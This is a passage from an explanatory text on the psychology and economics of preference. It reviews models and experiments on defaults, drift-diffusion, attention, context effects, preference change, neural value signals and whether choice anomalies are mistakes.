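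The Dutch register is a much larger but less controlled test. The government asked every adult to record a decision and listed those who didn't reply as having no objection. By January 2026, 34% had said yes, 31% had said no and 11% had left the decision to relatives or someone else. Among those who recorded a decision, 45% said yes, well below the 79% in the experiment. People who objected had more reason to reply, so the share saying yes would probably be higher if there were no default and everyone had to choose. But the experiment's 79% may be too high, because saying yes to a hypothetical question is easier than signing a register.

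Active choice can hide the fact that some people have no preference if the form allows only yes or no. When Virginia required people to make a decision about organ donation, about 24% of the first million people said they were undecided. A form without that option would have recorded them all as donors or refusers.

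## How do the mind and brain arrive at a preference?

A person who is undecided about organ donation can usually still decide if a form requires an answer. Psychologists have built mathematical models of how people do this, mostly by studying quicker decisions, such as which of two snacks to eat. They also use the models to try to explain how long people take to choose and, in some cases, where the value of each option comes from, which economists usually take as given in their models.

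### Gathering evidence until there is enough

The drift-diffusion model assumes that a woman choosing between two snacks gathers noisy evidence about which she prefers, and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. Her running total, x, starts at zero and changes every millisecond:

new x = old x + k(r_left − r_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are the values of the two snacks, k sets how fast the evidence builds up, and the noise averages zero. She takes the left snack if x reaches +1 and the right one if it reaches −1. If D is the difference in value and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the model implies:

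chance of choosing left = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2kD/s²))

average decision time = tanh(kD/s²) ÷ kD

The table uses k = 0.0002 and s = 0.02, which fitted real choices between snacks. With these values, the first formula reduces to the logit model.

| Difference in value (D) | Chooses the better snack | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 2.3 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 seconds |
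| 5 | 99% | 1.0 second |

The model therefore links choices and decision times, which a random utility model treats separately. If two people both choose the chocolate and one takes much longer, the slower one probably has the weaker preference, unless she is just more cautious. The model represents a more cautious person with thresholds that are further apart. Doubling the thresholds to +2 and −2 raises the success rate for a difference of 1 from 73% to 88%, but lengthens the average decision to 7.6 seconds.

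People also choose faster between two good options than between two mediocre ones, even when the difference in value is the same. The basic model can't explain this, because in it only the difference in value affects the evidence. One possible explanation involves where people look.

### Does looking at a snack make people choose it?

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that people give less weight to an option while they are looking at the other one. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, the evidence changes as follows:

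- **Looking left:** new x = old x + k(r_left − θ r_right) + noise
- **Looking right:** new x = old x + k(θ r_left − r_right) + noise

θ is the weight people give to an option they aren't looking at, relative to the one they are. If θ = 1, gaze has no effect, and if θ = 0, people ignore whatever they aren't looking at. In the experiment, 39 people rated 70 snacks and then chose one from each of 100 pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. The best estimate of θ was 0.3.

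Suppose a woman values the left snack at 5 and the right one at 8. While she looks left, the evidence moves towards the left snack at a rate proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6. While she looks right, it moves towards the right snack at a rate proportional to 8 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. If she divides her time equally, the average rate is 1.95 in favour of the right snack, and she chooses it about 88% of the time. But if she spends three-quarters of her time looking left, the average rate is 0.3 in favour of the left snack, and she chooses the worse snack slightly more than half the time.

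The model correctly predicted that people tend to choose the snack they looked at last and the one they looked at longer. In the model, gaze has a larger effect on the evidence when both snacks are good, which explains why people choose faster between them. The eye movements were important evidence for the model because θ = 0.3 fitted the choices and response times only a little better than θ = 1 did.

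However, people might look at a snack because they have already decided to take it. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two further predictions of the attentional model with data from six studies:

- The last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are good. In four datasets, it predicted the choice no better or somewhat worse.
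- People who choose the snack they had rated lower should have spent more extra time looking at it than people who choose the higher-rated one. In seven datasets, there was no significant difference.

Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the decision. In this model, a person settles on a snack, her eyes move to it about a third of a second later, and she usually presses the key after that. The model explained why people choose what they looked at last, and both results that the attentional model got wrong. It also fits the finding that people's eyes keep moving towards the chosen snack after they press the key. People asked which snack to reject look more at the one they are about to reject.

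But the new model underestimated how well looking time predicts choice. People who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it even when they looked elsewhere before deciding, which eye movements after the decision can't explain. A model that combined both ideas still made one of the original wrong predictions. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) also notes that the longer people look at an unpleasant item, the less likely they are to choose it. The attentional model predicts this, because attention to an unpleasant item counts against that item.

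Experiments that control what people look at give more direct evidence. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, found that showing people one of two options for longer led them to choose it 54.1% of the time (95% interval 52.3% to 56.0%), where 50% would mean no effect. Showing an option last had a similar effect (53.2%), but showing it first had none. By comparison, a θ of 0.3 implies that someone who spends 60% of her time looking at one of two snacks, each worth 5, will choose it about 67% of the time. So attention influences choices, but probably much less than the original estimate of θ suggests.

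### Models of the three context effects

A drift-diffusion model that gives each option a single value can't explain why a decoy helps the option it resembles. Two later models can, because they compare options one attribute at a time. In the earlier choice between speaker A, which is cheap, and speaker B, which has a long battery life, they would compare the speakers on price and battery life separately.

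Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced decision field theory in 1993, and Robert Roe joined them in 2001 to extend it to three or more options. In this theory, a shopper's attention switches at random between price and battery life. At each moment, an option gains or loses support according to how it compares with the others on the attribute she is considering:

new total = (part of the old total) + (momentary advantage) − (inhibition from the other options)

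Similar options inhibit each other most. This produces all three effects:

- **Attraction:** the decoy usually compares badly, so its total becomes negative. Suppose it is −3 and the inhibition between the decoy and B is 0.1. The last term then adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to B's total. A is too different from the decoy to benefit much.
- **Similarity:** when the shopper thinks about battery life, B and a similar speaker both gain, so they divide those choices between them. When she thinks about price, A gains alone.
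- **Compromise:** the middle option and each extreme inhibit each other. The two extremes therefore tend to rise together and split their choices, while the middle option rises alone.

Marius Usher and James McClelland objected in 2004 that real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so a decoy shouldn't be able to help its neighbour in this way. In 2014, Jennifer Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote proposed a simpler model, the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator. During each decision, every option's total rises at a constant rate, and the person chooses the first option to reach the threshold. The rates vary from one decision to the next. They depend on comparisons with the other options, in which small differences get more weight relative to their size than large ones do.

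Suppose A scores 6 for price and 4 for battery life, B scores 4 and 6, and the decoy scores 3.5 and 5.5. A and B each beat the decoy by one point in total. If the weight on a difference is e^(−0.5 × difference), the comparisons with the decoy contribute:

- **To B:** 0.5e^(−0.25) + 0.5e^(−0.25) = 0.78
- **To A:** 2.5e^(−1.25) − 1.5e^(−0.75) = 0.01

B's total therefore rises faster. The compromise effect follows if we also assume that people value balanced options more. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes the model as giving disadvantages more weight than advantages, which also helps a compromise because extreme options have the largest disadvantages. But this weighting works against the similarity effect, because an option unlike the other two benefits from being different only if advantages count for more. This conflict could explain why people who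 show a strong compromise effect tend to show a weak similarity effect.

Both models can reproduce all three effects, but this isn't a demanding test because their designers built them to do so. Predicting individual choices is harder. In 2014, Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp compared decision field theory with standard random utility models. All the models did equally well on ordinary sets of products, but decision field theory did better on sets chosen to distinguish them. Noguchi and Stewart's model fitted the three effects about as well as its rivals, so we can't tell from the effects alone which mechanism is right. None of these models explains how the layout of information can reverse the effects, unless the layout also changes which comparisons people make.

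### Three accounts of where values come from

The models above require numerical scores, such as a 6 for price. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006 to explain choice without them. In their theory, a person compares an amount with others that she remembers or can see, and its value to her is the share of those amounts that it beats.

Suppose a man thinks of ten sums he has recently received: $1, $2, $3, $5, $8, $12, $20, $40, $90 and $300. A gain of $50 is larger than eight of them, so its value is 0.8. A gain of $100 is larger than nine, so its value is 0.9. The second $50 adds much less value than the first, as in prospect theory, but only because he comes across small sums more often than large ones.

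If this is right, experimenters should be able to change loss aversion by changing the amounts people see. Lukasz Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make it disappear or even reverse. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had faced different gambles, which could have distorted the estimates of λ. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart conceded that λ was an unreliable measure, but maintained that the range of amounts affected which gambles people accepted. How often people accepted the same $6 bet changed with the other bets on the list, which supports their claim.

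In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, which holds that people recall reasons for one option first and then for the other, and that recalling the first set makes the second harder to recall. A mug's owner starts with reasons to keep it, while someone choosing between the mug and money starts with reasons to take the money. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. This result is better evidence for the theory than the content of people's lists alone, because people who have already made up their minds might list reasons to justify their decisions.

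In the third account, constraint satisfaction, reasons affect which option a person prefers, but her emerging preference also affects how she judges the reasons. The two keep adjusting until they fit together. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak tested this in 2004 by asking people to rate features of jobs, such as the salary and the commute, before and after they considered two job offers. Giving one job a better location led people to favour it and to rate its features unrelated to location more highly. These changes, called coherence shifts, began before people had made their final choice.

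Simon, Krawczyk, Bleicher and Holyoak reported in 2008 that people's ratings, after shifting, moved back towards their original levels with time. This supports the weak thesis of construction, because people seem to have had earlier views to return to.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Choosing might change preferences too. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate several products, choose between two of them and then rate them again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. Rejecting something good is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

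Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can occur even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose people's ratings of an album are always one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A woman rates two albums at 7, so each is really worth 6 or 8 to her, which we assume are equally likely. Half the time, the albums are worth different amounts. She then chooses the better one, and her second ratings average 8 for the chosen album and 6 for the other. The other half of the time, the albums are worth the same, and their second ratings are equal on average. Across all cases, the average gap therefore grows from zero to one point, though her taste stays the same.

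Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general proof was incorrect, although a version of it holds under additional conditions. The problem is still real, because Chen and Risen found spreading even in people who rated everything twice before choosing, when the choice couldn't have affected the ratings.

Researchers can measure this artefact in the same way and subtract it, or have people choose without knowing what the options are. In one such experiment, people saw two nonsense strings for two milliseconds and believed they had chosen between holiday destinations. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

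*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect size of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of ordinary studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average of 0.40 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. Choosing does seem to change what people like, but less than psychologists had thought.

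Preferences may begin to change while people are still deciding. Lee and Holyoak (2024) treat this change as a kind of coherence shift, and Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, explain how it could happen without dissonance. Suppose a woman rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally because both are tasty. When she has to choose, taste gives her no reason to prefer either one, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, so she rates the orange higher.

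Lee and Pezzulo simulated such choices with drift-diffusion models, using ratings from 457 people. The simulations correctly produced more spreading after difficult choices. Models that treated taste and nutrition as separate evidence also produced more spreading when one snack was better on taste and the other on nutrition. But the average spread after difficult choices was at least 0.23 in every version, compared with 0.08 in the real data. Their account also can't easily explain the experiment with nonsense strings, where people had no attributes to think about. That result fits better with dissonance, or with people inferring that they must have liked what they chose.

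It is unclear how long these changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an old experiment in which ratings of books remained spread apart for half an hour, and another in which the effect on ratings of jobs was gone after 90 minutes. Neither experiment removed the artefact. Tali Sharot and colleagues looked for an effect after three years but, as Izuma and Murayama point out, they didn't report a significant difference from the control condition at that point. Lee and Pezzulo cite evidence that the shift is largest during the decision and then partly fades.

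Preferences also vary over shorter periods. According to *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024), people who chose between the same pair of snacks twice in one session were less likely to pick the same snack again if more trials separated the two choices. Noise that was independent from trial to trial would make people equally inconsistent at any interval. Some of what random utility models treat as noise may therefore be slow changes in preference.

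### Are there values in the brain?

If people compare very different things, such as a holiday and a new sofa, they might convert them to a common scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that this assumption led neuroscientists to look for signals of value. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chooses equally often between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. They found three main types of neuron:

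- **Offer value:** the activity follows the value of one of the juices on offer.
- **Chosen value:** the activity follows the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses.
- **Chosen juice:** the activity shows which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount.

Chosen-value neurons are the best evidence for a common scale, because they respond about equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple. An offer-value neuron might be responding only to the amount of one juice, since a juice's value rises with its amount. In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that neurons' responses to a juice didn't depend on which other juice was available. This resembles context independence, but the experiment offered only two juices at a time, so it didn't test decoys.

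Brain scans suggest that humans have similar signals. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 imaging studies in 2013 and found that activity increased with subjective value in the ventral striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. A 2014 meta-analysis by John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also found consistent value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But Bartra's team found that other areas responded strongly to both very good and very bad outcomes. Those areas probably signal importance or arousal, which is easy to mistake for value in an experiment with only good outcomes.

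Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not use economic values to make choices at all. Economists infer values from choices, but choices can fit a set of values even if the brain never calculated those values. A monkey could learn a rule such as taking the grape juice unless there is more than three times as much apple juice. People often use shortcuts too, such as comparing options on one attribute. Neurons whose activity rises and falls with value could be helping to carry out such rules, or signaling attention or expected reward.

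Interfering with brain activity gives better evidence about what a signal does. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' choices. In mice, switching off part of this region made choices more erratic. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose normally after researchers inactivated a different part. These results suggest that some of the region contributes to choices in some species. They don't refute Hayden and Niv, because disrupting a learned rule would also make choices erratic.

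### Dividing by the other options

Even if the brain does represent values, the other options might alter the signals. Many neurons in the visual system respond less to a light when there are other bright lights nearby. Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher proposed in 2013 that the brain treats values in a similar way, called divisive normalization. In a simple version, the signal for an option worth v is:

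signal = K × v ÷ (c + the sum of the values of all the options)

K and c are constants. Suppose K is 20, c is 10, and a woman chooses between snacks worth 10 and 8 and a third, less attractive snack. The last column uses the logit model to calculate how often she picks the best snack when she picks one of the top two:

| Value of third snack | Signal for best | Signal for second | Difference | Picks best over second |
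|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 × 10 ÷ 30 = 6.67 | 20 × 8 ÷ 30 = 5.33 | 1.33 | 79% |
| 7 | 20 × 10 ÷ 35 = 5.71 | 20 × 8 ÷ 35 = 4.57 | 1.14 | 76% |

A better third snack brings the signals for the other two closer together, so she makes more mistakes. This violates context independence. But the order of the signals never changes, so this form of normalization can't explain why a decoy helps the option it resembles.

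Louie, Khaw and Glimcher found the predicted effect in both monkeys and people. Their human participants first bid for snacks and then chose among three at a time. The more valuable the worst snack was, the less reliably they chose the better of the other two.

In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce this in a direct replication or an eye-tracking experiment, both registered in advance. They found instead that valuable distractors attracted people's gaze. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that normalization does influence such choices. A modestly sized experiment could easily miss or exaggerate an effect as small as the 3 percentage points in the table.

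Other researchers had reported the opposite effect, in which a valuable distractor helped people choose more accurately between the other two options, but that didn't replicate either. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018), an earlier article by Gluth and two colleagues, found that valuable distractors slowed people down and sometimes led them to choose the distractor, but didn't change how they chose between the other options. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* acknowledges that there is little consensus on whether distractors make decisions better or worse. Its own experiment supports a harmful effect that depends on the parietal cortex, since stimulating part of that area disrupted the effect.

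Normalization also implies that people should choose less reliably between two good snacks than between two mediocre ones with the same difference in value. But Zylberberg and colleagues cite evidence that people choose faster and more accurately when the options are better, and suggest that people may put more effort into such decisions. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025), the values of all three options affected people's choices, speed and confidence. A third option can therefore affect a choice without changing the signals for the other two, because people have to spend time ruling it out.

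## Are the anomalies mistakes, and do experience and high stakes remove them?

A model of how people compare snacks doesn't show whether they choose well. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if someone who had the chooser's information, fully knew her goals and could calculate perfectly would choose differently for her. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake. A woman who picks the first acceptable phone tariff from a list of fifty could probably do better, but comparing them all might take an evening and save her $2.

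Some defenders of human choice argue that the anomalies are reasonable responses to information that experimenters overlooked. If so, in many of these cases people could not have chosen better. Others argue that the anomalies come from shortcuts that suit a limited mind, which would mean that people could choose better but aren't making mistakes.

### What a description gives away

A listener can infer different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only when the frames are information equivalent.

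In ordinary speech, two frames that describe the same fact often convey different information. People shown a cup filled to the halfway line are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full. They are also more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. A patient who hears "90% survive" therefore has some reason to think better of the treatment than one who hears "10% die".

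*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to defaults and menus. In one experiment, people imagined setting their state's policy on organ donation. Those willing to donate were much more likely to make donation the default, so a default carries information about what the policymaker thinks. A menu can be informative too. A shopper who knows her tastes are average but doesn't know what a good camera costs can reasonably choose the middle option.

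They propose a stricter test of rationality than invariance, which they call dynamic coherence. Choices pass if a context changes them by as much as its effect on people's beliefs would predict. Two of them applied the test to Hsee's problem about the programmers. Participants who had seen one or both candidates estimated how much experience applicants typically had. The researchers gave these estimates to other people, who each set a salary for a single candidate. The salaries showed the same reversal even though nobody in the second group had compared the candidates, so the inferences alone were enough to produce it.

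The same reasoning can even make transitive preferences look circular. Consider three sound systems with invented attributes, where higher numbers are better:

| | Harmonic range | Sound depth | Acoustic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
| C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

Option A beats option B on two of three attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who doesn't know what a normal sound depth is, and who forgets the earlier pairs, can only judge each pair by itself. If she cares about the three attributes equally, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In an experiment with these options, a third of participants made choices that failed a standard statistical test of transitivity.

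If framing effects come from inference, people who are better at inferring what a speaker implies should show them more. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, using sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. Participants then said which group was naturally better at maths. Those who named the group that the sentence treated as the standard had scored 80% on a separate test of such implications, compared with 70% for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing affects only careless readers. But the study concerned stereotypes, not choices between goods. And in the report that participants read, the two groups performed equally well, so a sensible way of interpreting speech had led many of them to a belief that the evidence didn't support.

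Information explains some anomalies better than others. Drazen Prelec and his colleagues calculated how much a third product should change people's choices, given what people could infer from it about the market. The actual attraction and compromise effects were somewhat larger than calculated. Preference reversals between bets and the choices people make in Allais's gambles are harder to explain this way, because people were told every prize and probability.

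### Rules that ignore information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can outperform a complicated one in the environments it suits, a property he calls ecological rationality. For example, someone using the take-the-best rule to judge which of two cities is larger checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether only one of them is a capital, and ignores the rest if that clue settles it. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 sets of real data. Multiple regression, which weighs every clue, was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new data (71% against 68%) because regression had also fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

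Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a similar rule for gambles in 2006, called the priority heuristic. For gains, it has three steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the option with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option with the lower chance.
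3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger top prize.

A person following the rule might first choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, which differ by more than 400, so she takes the certain 3,000. She might then choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The worst outcome of each is nothing, with a 75% chance in the first and an 80% chance in the second. That difference is too small to count, so she compares the top prizes and takes the chance of 4,000. The rule produces the common-ratio effect without weighting probabilities, and it produces Allais's pattern in the same way.

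However, following the rule, she would also take $15 for certain over a 99% chance of $100. Its inventors limit it to gambles with similar expected values, but then she needs another way to tell whether the values are similar. The success of such rules at judging which city is larger also doesn't show that a rule for gambles serves her goals, because researchers can look up the larger city and score the rule against the answer, but no such answer exists for which gamble a person should prefer.

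### Making the best of limited time

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argued in 2020 that psychologists should judge a way of thinking by what it achieves minus what it costs. They call it resource-rational if no other procedure available to that mind would do better on this measure:

net benefit = expected value of the resulting choice − cost of time and effort

Suppose a man pricing a chair starts from a figure that is $8 too high. Each round of thought halves the remaining error and costs him 60 cents' worth of effort, and each dollar of error costs him a dollar. The first three rounds save him $4, $2 and $1. A fourth would save only 50 cents, so he stops with a price that is still $1 too high. His price is biased towards his starting figure, as in anchoring, even though he thought for as long as it was worthwhile.

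The account predicts that if each dollar of error cost him $10, he would continue for seven rounds and end up about 6 cents too high. It explains less well why an efficient mind would start from the digits of a social security number. Because nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly, a theorist can often assume a cost that makes a bias look efficient.

Andrew Howes and his colleagues applied the idea to context effects in 2016. They assume that people estimate each option's overall value with some error, but can usually tell which of two options is better on a single attribute, so a decoy provides useful evidence. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a shopper knows nothing about speakers A and B except that B beats a third, randomly chosen speaker. She should choose B, because A's expected value is 0.5 and B's is 0.67, the average for the better of two random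 options.

If a shopper could work out each option's value exactly, she would learn nothing from a decoy. The attraction effect should therefore fade when one option is clearly better overall. In a 2017 study of gambles, George Farmer, Howes and two colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the expected values were far apart but persisted when they were closer. The theory doesn't explain as easily why decoys stop working when pictures replace numbers. Pictures should make overall value harder to calculate, and so make a decoy more useful, unless they also make it hard to see that the decoy is inferior.

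### Can noisy numbers look like risk aversion?

People often turn down small bets that favour them. Diminishing marginal utility can't explain this, because a utility curve that bent sharply enough to make someone refuse a bet over a few cents would also make them refuse extremely good bets for larger sums. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that people represent sums of money imprecisely, much as they estimate the number of dots on a screen, and then make the best guess they can. They suggest that someone who turns down a small favourable bet may not dislike risk at all.

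In their model, a sum X produces an internal signal, r, equal to ln X plus random noise with standard deviation ν. The person also has an idea of what sums are usual. Her expectations about ln X have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best estimate of ln X combines the two:

estimate = μ + β(r − μ), where β = σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²)

Because β is less than 1, she shrinks every signal towards the usual amount, so large sums seem smaller than they are and small sums seem larger. This is sensible, because an unusually high signal is probably partly noise. But it also makes a prize seem closer to a sure sum than it is.

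Take a choice between 5 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 10 cents. Khaw and colleagues fitted the model to one participant from a 1951 experiment, with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, which makes β about 0.93. On average, the prize then seems 2^0.93 = 1.91 times as large as the sure sum instead of twice as large. Half of 1.91 is less than 1, so she usually keeps the 5 cents. With a chance p of winning X and a sure sum C, the model gives:

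chance of taking the gamble = Φ([ln(X/C) − ln(1/p) ÷ β] ÷ (√2 × ν))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an even chance against 5 cents, it gives:

| Prize | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 9 cents | 6% |
| 10 cents | 31% |
| 11 cents | 68% |
| 12 cents | 91% |

She is indifferent when X = C × (1/p)^(1/β), which is about 10.5 cents here (the article gives 10.7). Without noise (ν = 0), she would be indifferent at 10 cents and would always choose the same way. The noise therefore produces both her inconsistency and her apparent caution.

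The formula depends only on the ratio of X to C, so multiplying both sums by the same number shouldn't change what people choose. Khaw and colleagues tested this by giving 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. When the researchers plotted the results against the ratio, those for different sure sums nearly coincided, although those for the highest sure sum differed somewhat. Students who chose more randomly were also more risk averse, as the model implies. A replication by other researchers linked both tendencies to a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers.

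The prediction about ratios did worse in the team's next experiment. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. The size of the stakes changed the percentage by which their prices departed from expected value, and even whether the prices were above or below it. The simple model also applies only to quick, intuitive judgments. The team accepts that numerate adults can calculate an expected value exactly if they try, so the model can't explain why someone who has done so would still refuse the bet.

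### When the options are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, place the difficulty in the comparison between options instead of in the numbers. It is easy to choose between two phone plans if one has both the lower monthly fee and the lower charge for data. If one has the lower fee and the other the lower charge, the customer has to work out how much each matters. In their model, the ease of comparing x and y rises with this ratio:

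difference in value between x and y ÷ dissimilarity of x and y

Options are hardest to compare when they differ greatly but are worth about the same. People make more errors when choosing between such options, but the errors don't favour either one. When people price an option using a list of sums, the difficulty of comparing biases their answers towards the middle of the list.

This can produce a preference reversal in someone whose preferences never change. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $16, and a woman values the P bet at $3.90 and the $ bet at $3.50. The P bet almost certainly pays $4, so she can easily compare it with cash, and her price moves only 2% of the way towards the list's $8 midpoint, to $3.98. The $ bet is much less like cash, so her price for it might move 40% of the way, to $5.30. She usually chooses the P bet but puts the higher price on the $ bet.

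The same pull can look like probability weighting. Suppose someone would value a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50 if she could compare the two perfectly. She may instead say $4, as if she gave small chances extra weight. But if the researcher asks what chance of $25 is as good as $2.50 for certain, the middle of the list is 50%, so she may say 20%, as if she gave small chances too little weight.

Shubatt and Yang found this switch in their experiments. They also found that the usual excess of preference reversals disappeared when people valued bets in probabilities instead of money. They produced matching results with delayed payments, where nobody had looked for such results before. In large sets of choices, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest.

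The model explains a wide range of results with one idea, and its new predictions make it more than a redescription of old findings. But it doesn't obviously explain the disease problem, because rewording the programmes doesn't change the trade-off between lives and odds. The mug experiments are also hard for it to explain, since sellers and choosers compared the same mug with the same sums of money. In the original studies of preference reversals, people could name any price, so the model needs an assumption about where the "middle" was.

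### Do people stand by their violations?

If the anomalies are mistakes, people should want to correct them once they understand them. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave students Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. Students who violated the independence axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When the students answered again, most of the violators kept their answers.

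Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a different result in 2022 by reversing the order. Participants first decided, with real money at stake, whether they wanted general rules such as independence and transitivity to govern their choices. Most wanted the rules. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them where their choices broke a rule they had selected. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

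Participants in the earlier study had already committed themselves to an answer, while those in the later one had committed themselves to a rule, and some of them may have changed an answer to look consistent. So how people judge their own violations seems to depend partly on how researchers ask them, which is awkward for a test meant to separate true preferences from constructed ones.

Other methods try to spot improvable choices without asking people to revise them. Bernheim and colleagues compared three of them. Their main experiment had 999 participants, who chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30. The certain sum was $1 above the gamble's expected value half the time and $1 below it the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take it in 50% of choices. In other tasks, the researchers multiplied both probabilities by 0.2 to test for the common-ratio effect. The three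 methods gave three answers:

| Method | What counts as a warning sign | Verdict on caution and the common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person writes down the odds or prizes wrongly | Not explained by errors |
| Confidence | The person rates her confidence below 50 out of 100 | Their absence is the error |
| Matching | The same pattern appears in tasks without risk | Both are errors |

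People who wrote down the odds and prizes correctly took the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got something wrong. So misunderstanding the gambles didn't make people cautious. A lack of exact figures didn't either, since the table stayed on the screen while they chose, though some may not have used it to calculate.

Confident participants were more cautious, taking the certain sum 78% of the time, compared with 43% when confidence was low. Only the confident choices showed the usual common-ratio effect. Yet similar patterns appeared in the tasks without risk, where both options were fixed payments. When one payment was stated outright and the other had to be calculated, people took the stated one 64% of the time, though it was larger only about half the time. When both had to be calculated, they took the matching option 14 percentage points less often, similar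 to the 17-point common-ratio effect with real gambles.

Bernheim and colleagues don't completely trust any of the three results. The test of understanding missed a quarter of the plain errors in the tasks without risk. Low confidence often meant only that a person had taken a gamble and knew it might lose. The matching pattern mostly faded among people who understood that there was no risk, which agrees with what Oprea's critics said about his mirrors. The result from the test of understanding seems the safest of the three, but it covers only the errors that the test can detect.

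### Does experience uncover a preference?

Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people act on impulse when a task is new and come to act on stable preferences after practice, feedback and real rewards. Anomalies should therefore be common among beginners and rare among experts.

In a 2003 study at a sports-card show, the economist John List tested whether trading experience makes people less reluctant to part with what they own. He gave each person one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of other visitors. People who dislike parting with things may avoid becoming dealers, so experience may not have caused the difference. But in an experiment published in 2011, List randomly assigned some people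 to gain trading experience, and they became less reluctant to swap.

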